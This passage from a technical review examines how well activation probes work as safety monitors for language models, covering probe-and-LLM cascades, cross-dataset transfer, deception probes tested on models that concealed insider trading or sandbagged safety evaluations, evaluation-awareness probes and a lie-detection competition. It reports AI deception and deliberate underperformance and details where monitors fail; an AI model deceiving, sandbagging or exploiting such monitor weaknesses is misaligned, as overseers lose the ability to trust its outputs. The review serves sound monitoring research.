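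The result for refusals is stronger evidence that activations help. The text-only monitor included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and combining it with activations caught 11 percentage points more refusals with about half as many false alarms. For injected instructions, the percentages in the table represent two cases and one case out of 38, so they are almost no evidence of which monitor is better. For web tasks, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration examples, too few to set a threshold for either monitor.

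A monitor with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao fitted a monitor to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% limit on false alarms, it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% limit did worse than the original, so this shows what can happen but is not a recommended method.

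A gain over a text classifier also doesn't show that the monitor needed the activations from the original conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) altered transcripts, for example by giving them a new system prompt, and ran them through the same model again. They trained separate monitors on the original and replayed computations to predict the model's original behaviour, such as whether a user's hint had changed its answer. Access to the original computations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. These monitors were small sets of extra weights added to the model, so a simple probe might benefit more or less from the original computations. But the result suggests that someone with the transcript and a copy of the model could recover most of the signal by running the model again.

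### Deferring uncertain cases to a language model

A service can combine a probe with a language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe passes inputs that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and Gemini classifies the rest.

The researchers report that a cascade can have a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives 3% for what seems to be the same setting. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving, because the error bars overlap and the researchers compared settings on the test data.

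The category scores suggest why a cascade of the rolling attention probe and Flash might outperform either one alone. The probe misses fewer existing jailbreaks and flags fewer harmless security questions, while Flash misses half as many of the red-teaming prompts. If the probe is confident mainly when it is right, the cascade keeps the probe's strengths and uses Flash for the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly reports that a probe combined with a small text classifier was more robust than a set of text classifiers that used more compute.

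How much a second check helps depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 91 harmful and 6,999 harmless requests. Suppose Flash then checks only these, and the service acts only if Flash agrees. Flash misses 8.6% of short attacks, so about 84 harmful requests would remain flagged. If the harmless requests were like ordinary prompts, Flash would flag 0.3% of them, or 21, and precision would rise from 1.3% to 80%. But the probe's false alarms are probably not typical of ordinary prompts. If they resemble the short hard negatives, of which Flash flags 14.1%, 986 would remain flagged and precision would be only 8%. Predicting how a cascade will perform therefore requires a test set of hard negatives.

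The rule for choosing which cases to defer also has to suit the share of harmful requests in the traffic. McKenzie and colleagues send the language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the two scores. This consistently beat using either monitor alone with the same compute. But half the examples in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is an ordinary harmless one, and the same rule would send the language model cases that the probe could easily have classified alone.

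## Scoring on datasets the probe was not trained on

The Gemini tests use nine kinds of prompt chosen in advance. A monitor in use also receives kinds of input that nobody anticipated, and its accuracy on them depends on what its probe learned to detect. A probe trained on examples of lying might instead detect a theatrical tone that accompanies lying in its training data. This is the concern behind premise 3, that the labels track the intended property and not a correlate of it. Held-out examples from the same dataset usually share the correlate, so a dataset that someone else collected in a different way is a much better test.

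### Reading a transfer matrix

With several datasets for the same property, a researcher can fit a probe on each one and test it on all of them. The scores form a transfer matrix. These invented AUROCs are for probes that separate true statements from false ones:

| Fitted on | Tested on cities | Tested on sums | Tested on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Sums | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
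| Film reviews | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out scores, which average 0.96. The other six cells average 0.70. Each row shows how well one probe transfers. The film-review probe has the lowest score on its own data but transfers best, with an average of 0.79. Each column shows how hard a dataset is for probes trained on other datasets. Transfer can work in one direction only. For example, the film-review probe does fairly well on sums, but the sums probe ranks most pairs of film reviews in the wrong order.

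Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted test sets mostly changed one thing, such as the language of a text. Separately collected datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so a low score for a probe trained on one and tested on another shows that something failed to transfer, but not what.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) trains about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers, and tests them across the datasets. It reports recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best was a difference-of-means probe trained on a dataset about classifying encyclopedia entries, which averaged 92.8%.

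These results are encouraging, but recovered accuracy can be high even for a probe that does no better than chance. If the best probe on a yes-or-no dataset is right 62.5% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and so recovers 80% of that accuracy. The author told a commenter that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them. The datasets also clustered by the earlier paper they came from, and each paper had its own prompt style, so some of what transferred may have been the prompt style.

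The covariance-corrected direction did better than other probes within a dataset and worse across datasets. This fits the earlier two-number example, in which the correction became harmful once the covariance changed.

### Two results on deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the best-known transfer result for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted probes on two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Even so, they consider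 this insufficient for a robust defence.

In 2026 another researcher used three of the same datasets, on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, to test five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 cross-dataset scores. Each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. The mean across datasets was 0.468.

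The second result doesn't show that the first was wrong. Before starting, the researcher recalculated the nine published AUROCs for the 70-billion-parameter model from its released scores, and all nine matched. The two experiments also differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap:

- **Size.** Larger models may represent deception in a more general way. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an author of *The Geometry of Truth* reports that truth probes transferred better in larger Llama 2 models.
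- **Who wrote the text.** The 70-billion-parameter model wrote every response, and the small models only read them. A model that reads someone else's lie isn't lying, so its activations may reflect the wording more than any intention to deceive.
- **Training data.** The small-model probes were fitted on the insider-trading and sandbagging data as well, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used for testing. A narrow scenario may be a poor training set even if it is a good test.

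A full transfer matrix for the large model would help to separate these explanations, as would small models that write their own responses.

### What an AUROC well below 0.5 means

The role-playing probes did worst on sandbagging. Their AUROCs on the five models were between 0.157 and 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so chance, which would give about 0.5, can't explain them. An AUROC of 0.157 means that a randomly chosen honest response gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen deceptive one about 84% of the time. Using such a probe to flag deception would be worse than flagging responses at random.

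Reversing the scores would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, so the scores were related to the labels. But knowing to reverse them requires labels from the new dataset, which someone running a monitor wouldn't have.

A probe can produce reversed scores even if it detects deception. Suppose its score is $d + 2s$, where $d$ is 1 for a deceptive response and $s$ is 1 for a response in a theatrical style. In the training data, all deceptive responses are theatrical and no honest ones are, so they score 3 and 0. In the new data, all honest responses are theatrical and no deceptive ones are, so deceptive responses score 1 and honest ones 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.

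Something similar may have happened here, since the role-playing data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 even on the 1-billion-parameter model. This also suggests a shortcut, though the experiment doesn't show what it is.

These five scores lower the overall mean only slightly. The other 25 average about 0.52, so transfer was weak even without the reversals.

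### A lie-detection competition

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a competition in which 19 teams built lie detectors for Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when nothing pushed it to lie. Teams could see their scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.

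EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published AUROCs for the baseline methods and its own detector. The table shows the baseline probe with the highest average AUROC, a baseline that used a language model to judge the transcript, and the team's final detector with access to activations.

| Method | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
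|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Baseline judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| EleutherAI | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 |

The probe was excellent in one of the six cells and close to chance in four. The judge, which read only text, was excellent on Iris and poor on Notus, so detectors other than probes can also fail on new datasets.

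EleutherAI's detector relied mainly on a better-designed judge. It used its one linear probe only when a transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. The team had trained more than ten linear probes, but many that did well on development data fell towards chance on the leaderboard. The team later ran five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but had significantly reversed scores on at least one.

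The judge's success may also depend on something that only correlates with lying. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. Nothing in the reply could reveal which claims were lies. Three judges still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This shortcut would fail for a lie about something that only the model being judged knows.

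The team's scores are probably somewhat too high, because it tuned its detector against the same leaderboard for weeks. Another team overtook it on the last day, and the organisers had not yet announced results on the private test data when EleutherAI wrote its account.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A transfer matrix tests probes fitted on a single dataset, but people who build monitors usually combine all the data they have. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is designed for probes fitted on combined data. With $K$ datasets, the researcher fits a probe on $K-1$ of them, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every dataset has been left out once.

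David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested probes on datasets they were not trained on, using 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish attacks, such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, from harmless requests. Only seven of the datasets contain both attacks and harmless requests, which are both needed to calculate an AUROC.

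| Probe | Mean AUROC over seven datasets | Standard deviation | Accuracy over all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.164 | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.127 | 80.0% |
| MLP, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.131 | 79.8% |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.057 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.084 | 82.1% |

When the training and test prompts came from the same 29 datasets, the last-token linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. On datasets it was not trained on, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.814, and even the best probe reached only 0.918. The accuracies make the probes look better than they are, because labeling every prompt harmless would be correct 67.6% of the time.

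The best probe also changes from one dataset to the next. This table gives the share of prompts that three of the probes classified correctly when the dataset was left out of training:

| Dataset left out | Contents | Linear, last token | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | attacks through tool calls | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| Mosscap | direct prompt injections | 78.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
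| xLAM | harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Alpaca | harmless instructions | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The linear probe flagged 93% of the harmless prompts in xLAM and nearly all of those in APIGen-MT, so it probably treated tool use itself as a sign of an attack. Testing only on new attacks would not have revealed this problem, because the probe looks perfect on InjecAgent alone.

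A fixed threshold causes some of these errors. A probe can rank the prompts within each dataset well but give one dataset much higher scores than another. Suppose one dataset has an attack that scores 0.9 and a harmless prompt that scores 0.7, and another has an attack at 0.4 and a harmless prompt at 0.2. Each dataset has an AUROC of 1. If the two are pooled, the harmless prompt at 0.7 outranks the attack at 0.4, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Similarly, the MLP has a mean AUROC of 0.844 across datasets but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. Part of this drop may arise because a separately fitted probe scores each left-out dataset. The pooled figure is more relevant to a service that applies one threshold to mixed inputs.

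### Probes that follow the format of a prompt

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate by changing the correlate while keeping the property fixed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, that are meant to show whether a model recognises a test. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks with rigid layouts, such as multiple-choice questions, while prompts from real use are free-form. A probe could therefore separate the two by layout alone.

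Devbunova fitted a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to separate benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. A third set contained some of the same requests, rewritten by a language model as benchmark-style questions. A fourth contained tests in a casual format, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a conversational benchmark. Devbunova also fitted a second probe, the paired probe, on all four sets, so that each format appeared with both labels. The table shows the share of each set that each probe classified as a test.

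| Prompts | Intended label | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

In both sets where format and label disagreed, the ordinary probe's classifications matched the format. Tone didn't have this effect. When the language model made the requests more formal but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

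A request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, and the model may have treated it as one. If it did, the probe's output is correct even though it doesn't match the intended label. Settling this would require knowing whether the model treated each prompt as a test.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a label for whether a model takes a prompt for a test. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it did. They then used ten linear probes, fitted on the original model, to predict the symbol before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Four of the probes were directions between prompts that announced a test and prompts that didn't, and these had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

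One of these four directions reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. But the first word of a BBH prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so the direction may only have separated two kinds of task. The training that added the symbol may also have changed the activations the probes rely on, which could explain the low scores.

### Directions that change with the wording

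The result also depends on how the researcher words the statement that a task is a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wrappers that present a task as a test and six that present it as real use. Noël paired each test wrapper with each real-use wrapper around identical task text, and computed a difference-of-means direction from each of the 36 pairs.

Two directions from the same pair of wrappers, fitted on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different pairs of wrappers had an average similarity of 0.37. Probes with different directions can still give similar outputs, so this doesn't by itself show that their outputs differ.

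The more serious problem is what happens to conclusions about models. Researchers have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, with the score

$$\max_{\ell}\,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\rvert,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. This score also hides reversals, because AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both count as 0.3. Noël calculated its correlation with the logarithm of model size for four Qwen2.5 models. With one wording of the test prompt and three wordings of the real-use prompt, the correlations were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

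Correlations over four models are normally too noisy to interpret. But when Noël divided the test items in half, each pair of wrappers gave similar trends on both halves, so the differences come largely from the wording, not the choice of items. The test items also have a confound, since a bag-of-words classifier separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

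Two probes with the same accuracy may be right about different examples. If $a$ verdicts change from right to wrong and $b$ from wrong to right among $n$ examples, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b}{n}.$$

When 14 of 1,000 predictions change from right to wrong and 11 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, although 2.5% of the predictions have changed. Two yes-or-no probes that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of examples.

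The flip rate measures agreement example by example, but it looks reassuringly low when positives are rare. Suppose two monitors each flag 10 of 1,000 requests and have none in common. They still agree on 98% of requests. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each monitor flags. Here $p_e$ is 0.9802, so $\kappa$ is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement gives 1.

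*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) used both measures to study a very small change in a model's activations. Running the model with another number format, or with more inputs at once, rounds them differently. Khatri compared pairs of runs on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same spam and sentiment probes in both runs.

| Token the probe reads | Change in accuracy, in points | Verdicts that changed | Kappa |
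|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.999 |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.981 |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.965 |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.941 |

At the 20th generated token, about nine times as many verdicts changed as would be expected from the accuracy figures. AUROC also didn't reflect the changes, moving by at most 0.05 points. Rounding rarely changed a verdict directly, but it sometimes changed which word the model generated, and the two runs then continued with different text. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it appeared to match.

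Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than probes for easy tasks like spam and sentiment, because safety examples lie closer to the threshold. The same measures would help compare probes fitted on different datasets or wrappers. If two deception probes have equal AUROCs on a new dataset but a low kappa at their chosen thresholds, they are probably relying on different signals.

### Whether more varied training data helps

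Adding more training datasets isn't enough to fix poor transfer. In the leave-one-out results, each probe was trained on 28 datasets and still transferred poorly. A likely reason is that 22 of the 29 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well by identifying where a prompt came from. Adding another single-class dataset doesn't remove this shortcut, because the probe can learn to identify that source too.

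Devbunova's paired probe was trained on only four sets of prompts, but the format no longer predicted the label, and errors on the reformatted requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. Removing a specific correlation therefore seems to matter more than the number of datasets. The improvement may not extend to other prompts, because the test prompts came from the same four sets. Both real-use sets also drew on the same collection of user requests, so the probe may have learned to recognise their content. It classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use.

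Noël's results allow a more exact comparison between two kinds of variety. For scores averaged over $k$ wrappers and $n$ samples of test items, the error in a comparison between models has the variance

$$V_{\text{error}} = \frac{V_{\text{wrapper}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}.$$

Here $V_{\text{wrapper}}$ and $V_{\text{item}}$ are the variances from models responding differently to wrappers and to items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. If $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance from real differences between models, the reliability of the comparison is $V_{\text{model}}/(V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{error}})$, where 1 is perfect. With one wrapper and one sample, reliability on the Qwen2.5 models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. These estimates rest on four models and concern comparisons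 between models, not transfer, but they show why more examples in the same format may add very little.

EleutherAI found in the competition that one probe for all lies failed badly on subtler ones. It proposes training several narrow probes, for example for terse replies or factual errors, and having another system combine their results, but it hasn't tested this yet. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a reason not to give up on a single probe, since they found that two simple training sets were enough for good transfer on a large model.

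Varied data is easiest to collect when researchers know what the probe gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues knew that their attention probe failed on long inputs, so they could train on long inputs. Unknown correlates are harder to deal with. Researchers are most likely to notice one if they keep at least one dataset with both classes out of the whole process, including the choice of layer and threshold, and test on it only at the end.
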